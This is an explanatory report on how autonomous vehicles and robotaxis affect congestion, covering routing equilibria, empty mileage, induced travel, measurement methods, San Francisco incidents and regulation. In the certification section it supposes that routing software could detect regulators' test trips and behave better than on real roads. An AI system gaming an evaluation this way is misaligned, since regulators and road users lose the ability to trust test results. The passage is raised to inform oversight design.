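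At first, 100 of them go through B. The road from A to B then has 1,800 cars and takes 18 minutes, and the road from B to C has 9,100 cars and takes 91 minutes. The route through B takes 109 minutes in total, the same as the direct road, which has 1,900 cars.

Then everyone who drives from A to B switches to a CAV. In the example, a CAV takes up a quarter as much capacity as a human-driven car, so these 1,700 CAVs slow the road as much as 425 human-driven cars would. The road becomes much faster, so drivers who used to take the direct road switch to it until 525 of them go through B and both routes take 104.75 minutes.

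| Trip | Travellers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1,700, now in CAVs | 18 min | 9.5 min |
| A to C | 2,000 human drivers | 109 min | 104.75 min |
| B to C | 9,000 human drivers | 91 min | 95.25 min |
| All human drivers | 11,000 | 94.3 min | 97.0 min |
| Everyone | 12,700 | 84.1 min | 85.3 min |

The 425 additional drivers each save time by going through B, but they slow down 9,000 people on the road from B to C. That road has no CAVs, so its capacity hasn't grown. Human drivers lose 2.7 minutes on average, and CAV passengers save 8.5. Mehr and Horowitz note that this could happen if CAVs first spread in a high-income neighbourhood.

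A fourfold increase in capacity is more than the threefold increase they cite as the upper end of estimates, but a smaller gain would also lengthen travel times. If headways fell from 1.5 seconds to 1.0, capacity would grow by half. Drivers from B to C would lose 1.9 minutes, and total travel time would rise by 0.6% instead of 1.4%.

The loss comes from uneven adoption. If all 12,700 people used CAVs and the fourfold gain applied everywhere, the trip from B to C would take 27.5 minutes. If the CAVs from A to B were instead cautious, keeping headways a third longer than human drivers do, everyone going from A to C would take the direct road, and the trip from B to C would take 90 minutes, one minute less than before.

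Mehr and Horowitz also calculate an upper limit on the effect. If capacity grows by the same proportion on every road and travel times rise linearly with traffic, total travel time can be at most a third higher than without CAVs, however many starting points and destinations there are.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can make everyone's trip longer. Suppose 6,000 drivers travel from A to D, either through B or through C. The roads from A to B and from C to D are short but fill up quickly, and each takes n/100 minutes, where n is the number of drivers using that road. The roads from B to D and from A to C each take 50 + n/1,000 minutes. Drivers split evenly between the two routes, and every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

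Then the city opens a road from B to C that takes 10 + n/1,000 minutes. Drivers can now combine the two short roads, and in the new equilibrium, 2,000 of them do. Each short road then carries 4,000 cars and takes 40 minutes. All three routes take 92 minutes, 9 minutes longer than before, but no single driver can save time by going back to an old route.

CAVs can have the same effect without construction if they make a narrow road faster. Mehr and Horowitz use this network with a middle road that has little capacity for human drivers but more for CAVs. When 10% of the vehicles are CAVs, total travel time rises by 2.8%, from 504.3 to 518.6 in the paper's units. All routes in use take equally long, so human drivers and CAV passengers each lose about 2.4 minutes.

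In another version, CAVs raise capacity on all five roads, by about 10% on four of them and by more on the middle one. Mehr and Horowitz report that total travel time is higher with only CAVs than with none. However, the total travel time they give for human drivers alone fits a fifty-fold capacity gain on the middle road, not the doubling they state. With a doubling, total travel time would be slightly lower with only CAVs. The example therefore proves that CAVs can increase total travel time even when they raise capacity on every road, but this version requires an extreme difference in capacity gains between roads.

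The example by Yi and Wei described earlier, in which a few altruistic CAVs make traffic worse, uses Braess's network with an additional direct road from start to finish. Its CAVs take up as much road space as other cars, so a change in road capacity does not cause the delay.

According to the published travel-time formulas, each trip takes about 13.89 minutes without CAVs, if the units are minutes, and the empty direct road takes 18.3. A CAV that uses the direct road therefore loses 4.41 minutes. If the other drivers keep their routes, they save a total of 4.89 minutes, more than the CAV loses. This saving is measured against the CAV taking the best other route for traffic as a whole. But human drivers then change routes to suit themselves, which reduces their total saving to 4.38 minutes, slightly less than the CAV's loss.

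Total travel time increases by at most about 0.1%. Yi and Wei also prove that such CAVs can't increase the total if every route passes through the same junctions in the same order and drivers only choose between parallel roads from one junction to the next. Most street networks aren't laid out this way, so a planner would have to check the effect for each one.

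## How much do empty and additional trips add to congestion?

The routing simulations keep the number of trips fixed. In a real city, a robotaxi also drives empty to reach its next customer, and it delays other drivers as much as it would with a passenger. People who no longer have to drive may also travel more often or stop taking the bus.

### From passenger trips to vehicle-kilometres

If a fraction e of a robotaxi's distance is empty, then

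vehicle-kilometres per passenger-kilometre = 1 ÷ (1 − e)

The formula counts people who travel together as one passenger. With e = 40%, a robotaxi drives 1.67 km for every kilometre that somebody rides in it. If 5% of a city's car travel moves to such robotaxis, they drive 5% × 1.67 = 8.3% of the original mileage and replace 5% of it, so total mileage rises by about 3.3%.

The increase also depends on how people travelled before. The table gives the change in vehicle-kilometres for every 100 km people ride in robotaxis.

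| What people did before | e = 20% | e = 40% | e = 48% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove their own car | +25 | +67 | +92 |
| Took a human-driven taxi (a third of its distance empty) | −25 | +17 | +42 |
| Took the bus, walked, cycled or stayed at home | +125 | +167 | +192 |

A passenger who switches from the bus to a robotaxi adds the robotaxi's full distance to traffic, because the bus still runs. Robotaxis can reduce traffic when they take people to public transport. At e = 40%, someone who used to drive 15 km to work and now takes a robotaxi 2 km to a train station causes 3.3 vehicle-kilometres of traffic instead of 15.

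### From mileage to lost time

How much delay the extra mileage causes depends on how full the roads already are. In the Bureau of Public Roads formula with its usual settings, including the exponent of 4, a trip on a road at capacity takes 15% longer than on an empty road. An extra 3.3% of traffic increases the delay by 14%, however full the road is. For a trip that takes 20 minutes without traffic, this adds less than 2 seconds if the road is half full and 25 seconds if it is at capacity.

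Extra trips, like longer headways, delay drivers more when they cause a queue. Suppose traffic grows by 3.3% on a lane that can pass 2,400 cars an hour. If 2,300 cars an hour arrived before the increase, no queue forms, but if 2,400 did, a driver who joins the queue after an hour waits 2 minutes.

A kilometre driven empty may delay hundreds of people on a full road at five in the afternoon, but almost nobody at three in the morning. Unlike clever route choice, empty driving gives CAV passengers no advantage over human drivers, since both sit in the same traffic.

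### How much of a robotaxi's driving is empty?

The best measurements come from California, where robotaxi companies must report their mileage to the state's Public Utilities Commission. *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim) analyses Waymo's reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles. The reports separate miles without an assigned ride, miles on the way to a pick-up and miles with a passenger.

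Passengers were on board for 53.6% of the distance. The share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55% to 57% from mid-2025. Empty driving per trip fell from about 5.1 miles to 2.8 miles. Most of the steady decline was in the drive to the pick-up, probably because a larger fleet has a car closer to each customer. Miles driven without an assigned ride showed no clear trend.

The progress reversed in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard reports that the share of miles driven empty rose from 41.1% to 47.9%, while the number of rides fell by 3%. The published totals imply that empty driving per ride rose from about 2.8 miles to 3.9, and that roughly 85% of the additional miles had no passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been preparing for new areas, or that cars may have been badly distributed after a pause in motorway service.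 One quarter is too short to show whether the change will last. With an empty share of 47.9%, moving 5% of car travel to robotaxis would add 4.6% to total mileage instead of 3.3%.

Human-driven services also have a lot of empty mileage. *How Much Ridehail Travel Is Deadheading?* (Young, Allen and Wang, 2026) found that about a third of the distance driven for ride-hailing in Toronto in 2025 was empty, and that drivers spent about 48% of their time in the app without a passenger. The share of time is higher than the share of distance, probably because drivers without a passenger are parked some of the time. Studies that report shares of time therefore can't be compared directly with studies that report shares of distance.

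Abdelhalim, interviewed by Smith (2026) in *Why, Robot*, gave one reason why a central operator hasn't done much better than thousands of independent drivers. Robotaxis start from depots and must spread out across the city, while human drivers start from their homes and are already spread out.

Researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans used Waymo's California data to estimate how robotaxis would affect traffic in New York. According to *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026) in Streetsblog USA, whose publisher shares a parent company with Open Plans, Waymo's cars drive 0.71 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, compared with 0.49 for New York's Uber and Lyft cars. At those rates, robotaxis would drive 14.8% more miles than Uber and Lyft cars to provide the same rides (1.71 ÷ 1.49 = 1.148).

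If 2,000 robotaxis made trips in addition to the existing taxi trips, they would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day. If they only replaced trips by human-driven taxis, the increase would be about 38,000 miles a day, based on the same ratios. In this example, the number of new trips matters far more than the difference in empty driving.

In Streetsblog USA's *We Have More in Common With Urbanists Than You Might Think* (2026), a Waymo policy manager objects that New York is much denser than California, so cars would find their next passenger sooner. This is a reasonable objection to the 0.71 figure, but that density also makes it harder for cars to find a place to wait.

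### Where an empty car waits

A robotaxi without a customer can park, return to a depot or keep driving. Researchers at UC Irvine and UC Berkeley simulated 1,700 robotaxis serving 68,000 trips a day in San Francisco. In one version, idle cars could wait at the kerb. In another, the city banned this, and the software sent them on short made-up trips around areas where it predicted demand.

Under the ban, the fleet drove 564,650 km a day. Michael Hyland, one of the researchers, said in an interview that this was 60% more than with kerbside waiting, which implies about 353,000 km a day without the ban (Hubbard, 2026, *The Robotaxi Curb Dilemma*). The interview's introduction gives the result as a reduction of nearly 60% when cars may wait, but a fall from 564,650 to 353,000 km is a reduction of 37.5%.

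Waymo's policy manager gives a third figure, a reduction of more than 60% in empty miles alone. This is compatible with Hyland's figure. If kerbside waiting cut empty miles by exactly 60%, about 40% of all miles would be empty with waiting and 62% without it.

The difference of 212,000 km a day is large for a fleet of this size. At an average speed of 20 km/h, it would add about 440 moving cars to the streets at any moment, averaged over 24 hours. The study did not simulate congestion, so it does not estimate how much time other drivers would lose.

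Waymo proposed the study and helped design the experiments, but Hyland said that the researchers made the final choices and received no fleet data from the company. The direction of the result is hardly in doubt, but its size depends heavily on what cars do when they can't use the kerb. A company that rented enough garages could avoid much of the circling. Hyland also said that mileage increased much less when kerbside waiting was banned only in selected places.

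Waymo's policy manager argues that the company has good reason to avoid empty miles because it pays for the energy and wear of each one. However, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter* estimates that parking Waymo's cars for the hours they spent cruising empty would have cost $17 million to $27 million at downtown San Francisco and Los Angeles rates. An operator choosing between parking and cruising compares that fee with the cost of driving. It doesn't pay for the delay to other drivers, so that delay remains an externality even when the company manages its fleet carefully.

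The Hunter College researchers also found that the added mileage depends on how much of their empty time robotaxis spend parked. In California, the share is about 58%. If it fell to 25% in New York, the 2,000 cars would drive roughly another 62,000 miles a day, more than the 38,000 they would add by replacing human-driven taxis.

Kucera (2026), in *Op-Ed*, opposes giving Waymo free kerb space and argues that limiting the number of robotaxis would be a more obvious way to reduce their mileage. A limit would prevent new trips, but customers who took an Uber instead would still cause empty driving. In California, the city doesn't fully control either choice, since state agencies decide how many robotaxis may operate.

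### Do people travel more when they need not drive?

Induced travel is travel that people do only because travelling has become easier or cheaper. A person who can read or sleep in the car may accept a longer commute, and someone who can't drive may make trips that were impossible before. These trips can benefit the people who make them while slowing other road users.

A privately owned CAV can also drive empty. If it takes its owner 10 km to work, drives home to avoid parking fees and returns in the evening to pick the owner up, it covers 40 km a day instead of 20.

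Farah Naz and Stephen Mattingly of the University of Texas at Arlington combined 195 estimates of such effects from 26 articles, mostly about US cities (Nordqvist, 2026, *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic*). Total mileage rose by 5.95% on average. The increase was about 5.3% for shared vehicles and 6.9% for non-shared ones (Lopez, 2026, *The promise of self-driving cars hits a traffic snag*).

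These are estimates of mileage, and nobody measured them on streets with that many CAVs. Converting them into lost time requires another model, such as the Bureau of Public Roads formula, in which 5.95% more traffic increases congestion delay by 26%. Mattingly, quoted in Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2026), thinks such an increase in traffic is enough to "break the road" by jamming key junctions. Drivers who reach a junction an hour after the extra traffic begins would wait about 3.6 minutes if it was already at capacity, but would hardly notice a difference if it had 10% to spare.

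Riggs (2026), in *Are We Modeling but Not Measuring VMT for AVs?*, criticises the research behind the average. Many of the models assume that automation makes time in the car less of a burden, so they almost automatically predict more travel. Few use data on real robotaxi passengers, on fares, or on how fleets become more efficient with experience. Riggs notes that the empty share of Waymo's driving fell from about 63% to 44% after 2023.

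The criticism is strong on the size of induced travel. The fall in empty driving is weaker evidence because it doesn't show how many passengers would otherwise have walked or taken the bus, and it partly reversed in the latest quarter. Some older simulations predicted an empty share well below 44%, so they may have underestimated empty driving even if they overestimated new trips.

Harb, Walker and colleagues (2021) gave households around Sacramento a chauffeured vehicle to imitate life with a self-driving car (*Real-World Simulations of Life with an Autonomous Vehicle Suggest Increased Mobility*). The households used every other means of transport less, and public transport use fell the most. They used the car instead for both commuting and journeys to San Francisco, about 90 miles away. A chauffeured car resembles a privately owned CAV more than a robotaxi, whose passengers pay for each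 ride, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

### An early simulation of Berlin

Unlike most work on mileage, Maciejewski and Bischoff's *Congestion Effects of Autonomous Taxi Fleets* (2017) simulated the delay itself. They used MATSim, a traffic simulator that follows each traveller through a whole day, and a sample of about a tenth of the car traffic in and around Berlin. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the private car trips within the city with robotaxi trips. At 100%, 11,000 robotaxis served 278,507 trips.

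Robotaxis drove to customers on request, and the remaining private drivers adjusted their routes over repeated simulated days. The simulation used three alternative assumptions about how much road capacity would grow if every vehicle were autonomous. The table gives the average travel time within the city between 3 and 4 pm, in seconds.

| Car trips replaced | Same capacity | 1.5 times the capacity | Twice the capacity |
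|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 799 | 799 | 799 |
| 20% | 814 | 790 | 784 |
| 60% | 865 | 777 | 759 |
| 100% | 1,056 | 771 | 741 |

Without a gain in capacity, replacing 20% of trips made the average peak trip 15 seconds longer, and replacing all of them made it more than 4 minutes longer. Over the whole day, the average increases were only 4 and 65 seconds, because the extra cars added little delay outside the peak.

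The averages combine private drivers with robotaxi passengers. They leave out the time passengers wait for a car, which was more than 5 minutes in the peak at a 20% replacement rate. Since both groups use the same streets, 15 seconds is probably a fair estimate of the time human drivers lost in the model.

Robotaxis in the simulation were empty for only 17% to 19% of their driving time, and the demand for travel stayed the same. If 17% of their driving is empty, replacing 60% of car trips adds about 12% to the driving within the city. California's robotaxis are empty for 40% or more of their driving. At 40%, replacing only 20% of car trips would add about 13%. On this rough comparison, replacing 20% of trips would add closer to 66 seconds than 15 seconds per trip in the peak.

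### Can shared rides, easier parking or higher capacity make up for it?

Sharing rides between strangers is the most direct way to offset empty driving. If 40% of a robotaxi's distance is empty, it must carry an average of 1.67 separate parties over its occupied distance to match the mileage of private cars, even if sharing adds no detours. A robotaxi that carries two parties for half of its occupied distance and one for the rest averages 1.5, so it still drives 11% more than the private cars it replaces.

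Waymo's trips had about 1.4 passengers on average, which Abdelhalim takes as a sign of little interest in sharing. Most passengers who shared a car were probably already travelling together and would have used one car anyway. For human-driven ride-hailing, Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2021) lists conditions that a service would have to meet at the same time to avoid adding mileage. Most trips would have to include at least two other passengers, 70% of customers would have to come from taxis or private cars, and empty driving, which was never below 35% before the pandemic, would have to fall to 20%.

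Passengers who don't need to park also save the distance spent looking for a space, but this is rarely as much as the distance driven empty. A robotaxi that is empty for 40% of its distance drives 8.3 km for a 5 km ride. A private car would have to drive 3.3 km looking for parking to match it.

Higher road capacity could offset much more added traffic. In Berlin, traffic became faster at every replacement rate if CAVs raised capacity by half, but that result depends on the low share of empty driving. When robotaxis replace private cars, each must use road capacity 1 ÷ (1 − e) times as efficiently to break even, where e is the share of its driving done empty. That factor is 1.2 when 17% of driving is empty, 1.67 at 40% and 1.92 at 48%, so a factor of 1.5 would not be enough in the last two cases. Capacity on busy streets may not rise at all, because recordings show that current automated cars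 keep longer headways than human drivers at city speeds.

The most favourable recent result comes from Dallas–Fort Worth. Khaled Abdelghany and colleagues ran the region's official travel model 25 times with CAV shares of 25%, 50% and 100%, and compared the results with a forecast for 2045 without CAVs. Traffic delay fell by 33% when every car was a CAV, according to SMU's *Autonomous vehicles could potentially cut DFW congestion*. The researchers attribute the improvement to smoother, more coordinated driving.

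They also tested what would happen if people moved further out because they no longer had to drive. Total time on the road fell by at least 19% when households and jobs both moved away from the central counties. If only households moved, commutes could become longer.

SMU's account of the study doesn't mention empty trips. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the average mileage increase that Naz and Mattingly found would shrink the 33% improvement to about 16%, and 10.5% more traffic would cancel it. Robotaxis that drove 40% of their mileage empty would add that much traffic if they took over about 16% of car travel. The formula is a rough substitute for the regional model, but it suggests that the benefit depends on keeping empty driving low. The 33% figure also applies to a region without human drivers, so it doesn't show whether they would be better or worse off while sharing the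 roads with CAVs.

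## Could a city detect the effect on its own streets?

Since a city can't rerun a day without CAVs, it needs another way to estimate how fast traffic would have been without them.

### Replacing the rerun

Suppose a typical trip across a district took 20 minutes in the year before robotaxis arrived and 21 minutes in the year after. New jobs and roadworks may account for part of the extra minute, and a city can use a travel model to estimate how much. If the model predicts 20.6 minutes for the second year without robotaxis, their estimated effect is the remaining 0.4 minutes, or about 2%. Any error in the prediction makes this estimate wrong by the same number of minutes. For example, if the model misses a boom in home deliveries, the estimate will include the delay caused by delivery vans.

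The city can also use a similar district without robotaxis in place of the model. If trips there lengthened from 20 to 20.6 minutes over the same period, the estimate is again 0.4 minutes. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that travel times in both districts would have changed equally without robotaxis. This is doubtful when operators choose where to start, because they have good reason to pick busy districts with growing demand, where traffic might have slowed anyway. The city can at least check whether travel times in the two districts moved together in earlier years.

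The comparison district must also be somewhere the robotaxis don't affect traffic, and traffic effects spread far. Vasquez's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program* reports that when New York began charging cars to enter central Manhattan, trips within or into the charging zone became about 8% faster, and trips from the zone to other areas became 2.5% faster. Route choice makes the problem worse, because CAVs that crowd one road relieve another. In the earlier two-road example, selfish CAVs slowed road A by 2.4 minutes and sped up road B by 0.6 minutes. A city that used road B as the comparison would overstate the delay on road A as 3 minutes.

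The effect is easier to identify if service launches in different districts on different dates. With six districts, for example, the city can compare each district with service to those still waiting. Roadworks in one district can't explain a slowdown that follows the launch in all six, and a recession would affect the waiting districts too. The order of the launches must not follow demand, so a lottery would be best, but an operator would lose revenue by accepting one. Real launches also rarely happen without other changes to traffic. When San Francisco opened part of Market Street to Waymo in phases, the city said it would monitor traffic and the performance of Muni, its public transport service. But the plan also covered Uber Black and Lyft Black cars, so a slowdown there couldn't be attributed to Waymo alone.

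A city can't easily use a pause in service as a natural experiment, because the cause of the pause usually affects traffic too. *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026) reported that Waymo stopped all service in San Francisco at 4 am on 23 November 2026 because of approaching storms. Both the rain and the missing robotaxis affected traffic that week, and some Waymo passengers probably took an Uber instead.

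An operator could run a cleaner test by alternating its fleet weekly between two routing objectives, since trends and roadworks would affect both kinds of week about equally. But if commuters adjust as slowly as those in Ann Arbor appeared to, the test would measure only the immediate effect, before human drivers change their habits.

### The ride-hailing precedent

The closest precedent is a study of Uber and Lyft. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) compared San Francisco in 2010, when ride-hailing was negligible, with 2016, when it made up 15% of vehicle trips within the city.

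The ride-hailing data came from the interfaces that the companies' apps use, and gave the position of every available car every five seconds for six weeks in late 2016. A car disappeared from the data when its driver accepted a ride and reappeared after the drop-off, so the researchers could infer the trip in between. Speeds came from INRIX, a company that sells traffic data. The researchers had speeds in both years for about 1,450 road sections, about 0.3 miles long, at up to five times of day.

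The city's own travel model, SF-CHAMP, was calibrated to 2010 and did not include ride-hailing. Given the population, jobs and roads of 2016, it therefore estimated what traffic would have been that year without Uber and Lyft. Using 2016 inputs mattered because the number of jobs in the city had grown by 29%.

Travel times don't rise in proportion to traffic, so Erhardt and colleagues converted each observed time into the amount of traffic that would produce it:

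implied traffic = capacity × ((travel time ÷ empty-road time − 1) ÷ α)^(1/β)

This is the Bureau of Public Roads formula solved for traffic, with α usually 0.15 and the exponent β usually 4. With these values, a trip that takes 30% longer than on an empty road implies traffic 19% above capacity.

The researchers then estimated how the change in implied traffic on each section depended on the growth SF-CHAMP predicted, the number of ride-hailing cars, and their stops. Each ride-hailing car added the equivalent of 0.69 cars, which suggests it replaced 0.31 of another. Each pick-up or drop-off disrupted the kerb lane for about 145 seconds on major arterial roads, although passengers need only about a minute to get in or out. The researchers set the ride-hailing terms to zero to produce the middle column below.

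| Average weekday | 2010 | 2016 without ride-hailing | 2016 with ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle miles | 4.92 million | 5.28 million | 5.56 million |
| Hours of delay | 64,863 | 79,449 | 105,377 |
| Average speed | 24.0 mph | 22.9 mph | 20.9 mph |

Delay rose by 62%, compared with 22% in the case without ride-hailing. The average mile took almost 10% longer to travel than it would have without Uber and Lyft.

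Representatives of Uber objected that freight deliveries or tourism could have caused the extra congestion. Erhardt and colleagues show that tourism is an unlikely explanation, because the 22% growth in visitors would add at most 1% to trips within the city. They lacked the data to check deliveries. They point out that any other cause would have to slow the same roads at the same times of day as ride-hailing did. That rules out many candidates, but it may not rule out deliveries, because delivery vans also gather downtown on weekdays. With only two years of data, nobody can tell whether the streets that Uber and Lyft came to use most were already slowing before the companies arrived.

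Other studies found smaller effects. The US Department of Transportation's *Transportation Network Companies Have Increased Congestion Intensity by 0.9 percent* (2021) reports a nationwide analysis in which ride-hailing increased the intensity of congestion by 0.9% and its duration by 4.5%. That average includes many places where few people use ride-hailing. NYU Tandon's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic* describes a difference-in-differences study of a fee on rides south of 96th Street. Vignon, one of the study's researchers, denies that ride-hailing is a major cause of congestion and says that most cities lost 2% to 8% of their travel speed after Uber's entry. The San Francisco estimate of a 9% loss is just above that range, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a loss of this size is major.

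A study of CAVs would have to change one step of this method. Erhardt and colleagues had no record of the routes that cars took with passengers on board, so they assigned each trip to the quickest path. That is reasonable for counting cars, but if CAVs slow human drivers by choosing unusual routes, the assumption would remove that effect from the data. A city would therefore need data on the routes CAVs actually take.

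### How many days of data?

The simulated loss for human drivers in Ingolstadt was about 1.7%, far smaller than the ride-hailing effect. For a simple comparison of average travel times before and after a launch, the number of days needed in each period is:

days = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (daily variation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a change that didn't happen to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If a city's average travel time varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 8% (an assumed figure), detecting a 1.7% effect requires 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 ÷ 1.7)² ≈ 347 days of data before the launch and another 347 after it. At 250 working days a year, each period lasts almost 17 months.

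The formula treats the days as independent, but a burst water main can slow traffic all week. If each day's deviation has a correlation of 0.3 with the next day's, the number of days required rises to about 645.

Detecting a 10% effect, as in San Francisco, would take only ten days on each side. Halving the effect quadruples the number of days needed. The 1.7% loss came from a 40% CAV share. If the loss is proportional to the share, a city with 4% CAVs would have to detect a 0.17% loss, which would take 34,700 working days, or 139 years. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore can't detect an effect this small at today's fleet sizes.

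Matched controls reduce the number of days needed because rain and school holidays slow similar roads together. If the daily variations of a served road and its control have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between the two has a fifth of the variance in the formula, and the city needs 69 days instead of 347. At a correlation of 0.5, the control doesn't reduce the number of days, and below that it makes the estimate less precise.

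Using many roads further reduces the number of days needed. With ten matched pairs, seven days would be enough if the remaining variation in each pair were unrelated to that in the others. If a fifth of the remaining variance came from events that affect all the pairs, the city would need about 19 days.

Road-level data can also show where the loss occurs. If the whole 1.7% came from a third of the traffic, travel times there would rise by 5.1%. Even the simple comparison would then need only 39 days, provided that those roads were no more variable than the city as a whole. But the city must choose the roads in advance, because if it tested 1,000 unaffected roads, about 50 would appear to have changed by chance.

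None of this corrects a biased comparison. If roadworks add 2% to travel times on the served roads, a city with 1,000 days of data will measure that 2% very precisely and still be unable to tell that CAVs did not cause it.

Road speeds don't capture detours, so the city also needs door-to-door times for the same trips, for example from phones or navigation systems. Robotaxis could supply some of the speed data. *RoboSense*, a simulation study from September 2026, uses them as moving traffic sensors and reroutes some to cover more streets. In the simulation, coverage levels off at a point that depends on the robotaxi share. A fleet also can't measure traffic from before it arrived, and the city would be relying on data from the company it wants to check.

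### What San Francisco has recorded

San Francisco's routine monitoring shows no clear sign of a general slowdown on its main streets as Waymo's service grew. The county's transportation authority tracks how much extra time travellers must allow to be 95% sure of arriving on time. Between 2024 and 2025, this figure stayed at 22% on arterial roads in the morning peak and fell from 21% to 20% in the evening (SFCTA, 2025), and bus speeds stayed constant. On freeways, the evening figure rose from 37% to 61%. Without a comparison case, these data can't show whether robotaxis slowed traffic on either type of road, and they could miss a slowdown of a percent or two.

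Blocked lanes are easier to document, because each stall happens at a specific place and time. The largest recorded case began on 20 December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to state regulators, cites Waymo's own count of 1,593 stops longer than two minutes, involving 829 of its cars in the affected area. Together, the stops lasted at least 53 hours. In 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

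The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, immobilised Waymo cars blocked Muni vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. A stalled car also held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA believes its records greatly undercount the incidents because staff were too busy to write reports. It also says the effects of the robotaxis are hard to separate from those of the power cut, which would have slowed traffic even without them.

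Later accounts can get even basic numbers wrong. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary of a later hearing, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure apparently counts stops rather than cars.

Crowds and floods have caused similar trouble. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park, after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Heavy traffic had trapped the cars, which then added to the jam. The mayor later asked the state for standards covering autonomous vehicles at major events and in emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, Waymo cars also caused backups on flooded streets, a few days before the company's storm pause.

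Parking tickets are a poorer measure. Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in 2026 up to 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The rise partly reflects a larger fleet, and a ticket doesn't show whether the car was in anybody's way.

These records count obstructions but, except in a few individual cases, don't give the time other people lost. Muni could work out how much time its buses lost by comparing a bus's progress past a stalled car with the same trip on other days, if it knew exactly where and when each car had stopped.

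### Projections for New York

New York has no such records. Zipper (2026) reports in *Cities Like NYC Shouldn't Fall For Robotaxi Hype* that the city's only robotaxi trial, with eight Waymo cars, ended on 31 March 2026. The Hunter College estimate that 2,000 additional robotaxis would drive 293,800 miles a day is therefore a projection from California data.

A Waymo spokesman quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026) rejected the idea that the company could replace New York's whole taxi fleet. Waymo had just over 3,500 cars nationwide at the time, while New York City alone has more than 100,000 for-hire drivers. That objection applies to the scenario in which robotaxis take over existing trips across the city, but it is weaker against the scenario with 2,000 cars.

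The projection is in miles, which are hard to convert into minutes of delay. In San Francisco, ride-hailing added a similar distance, about 279,000 miles a day, along with 26,000 hours of delay. New York has far more streets to spread the traffic across, so its delay could be much smaller. But if the robotaxis concentrated in Manhattan, where many streets are already full, the two cities' delays might not differ much.

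### What operators must report

California collects more data on robotaxis than it did on early ride-hailing, but most of the data concern safety. Under rules that took effect in April 2026, companies report collisions, mileage, certain system failures and immobilised vehicles. Those still testing their cars also report braking events. The first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, lists no travel times or routes. Commercial operators must give the time and place of each immobilisation, but makers of privately owned CAVs need not. If most CAVs become privately owned, the state will know less about where they block traffic than it does with today's robotaxis.

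Since 2024, the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) has asked for more detail on stoppages under its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*. However, SFMTA says it can't see where vehicles stopped during the power cut, or for how long, because Waymo claimed confidentiality for its detailed report. The agency wants the commission to reject such claims, and notes that ride-hailing companies have fought over the same arguments for more than a decade. The CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (September 2026) covers permits, exemptions and airports, but doesn't list confidentiality among its issues, and it leaves the proceeding open.

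### Certifying and monitoring routing software

Psarou and colleagues call for realistic benchmarks, cautious deployment, and tools to monitor and regulate how CAVs choose routes. A regulator could use the benchmarks as a licence test. It would run an operator's routing software on several simulated street networks, compare human drivers' travel times with those in simulations with only human drivers, and refuse a licence if the increase exceeded a limit.

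Testing a finished program might take a few hundred simulated days, instead of the thousands needed to train one. But companies update their software often, and each update could need a new test. The result would also depend on how the simulated people behave. Two studies of the same 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt reached opposite conclusions about whether selfish CAVs became faster or slower, perhaps partly because their simulated people behaved differently. Two programs that each pass alone can also still send their cars onto the same road on the same morning, so the regulator would have to test competitors' software together.

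The regulator could test the program without seeing its code, by sending it trip requests and receiving routes in return, which makes trade secrets less of an obstacle to certification. However, the software could detect the artificial trips and behave better than it does on the road, as some diesel cars did in emissions tests.

Monitoring real traffic would detect the effect, provided that it covers whole fleets. Psarou and colleagues expect the delay from a single CAV to be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in traffic. Complete trip records would be the most useful data, but they reveal where passengers live and whom they visit, and they show competitors where demand is. The San Francisco study suggests a compromise, since its final analysis used only average counts of ride-hailing cars and their stops for each road section and time of day. Operators could supply such counts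 from their cars' actual routes and leave out any section with only a few cars. While fleets are small, that would exclude many quiet streets, but probably few of the busy ones where delay matters most.

Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, the web page of the Hunter College report, recommends that New York demand data from robotaxi companies, consider fees and control the number of licences. The city could include this in its regular licence reviews, in which the taxi regulator already examines congestion alongside drivers' earnings and waiting times to assess the number of for-hire vehicles (NYC TLC, 2026). California's motor vehicle department can now restrict a company's fleet size and where its cars drive, but only when public safety requires it (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and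 Transit*). It probably could not restrict a fleet just for making everyone else's trip a minute longer.
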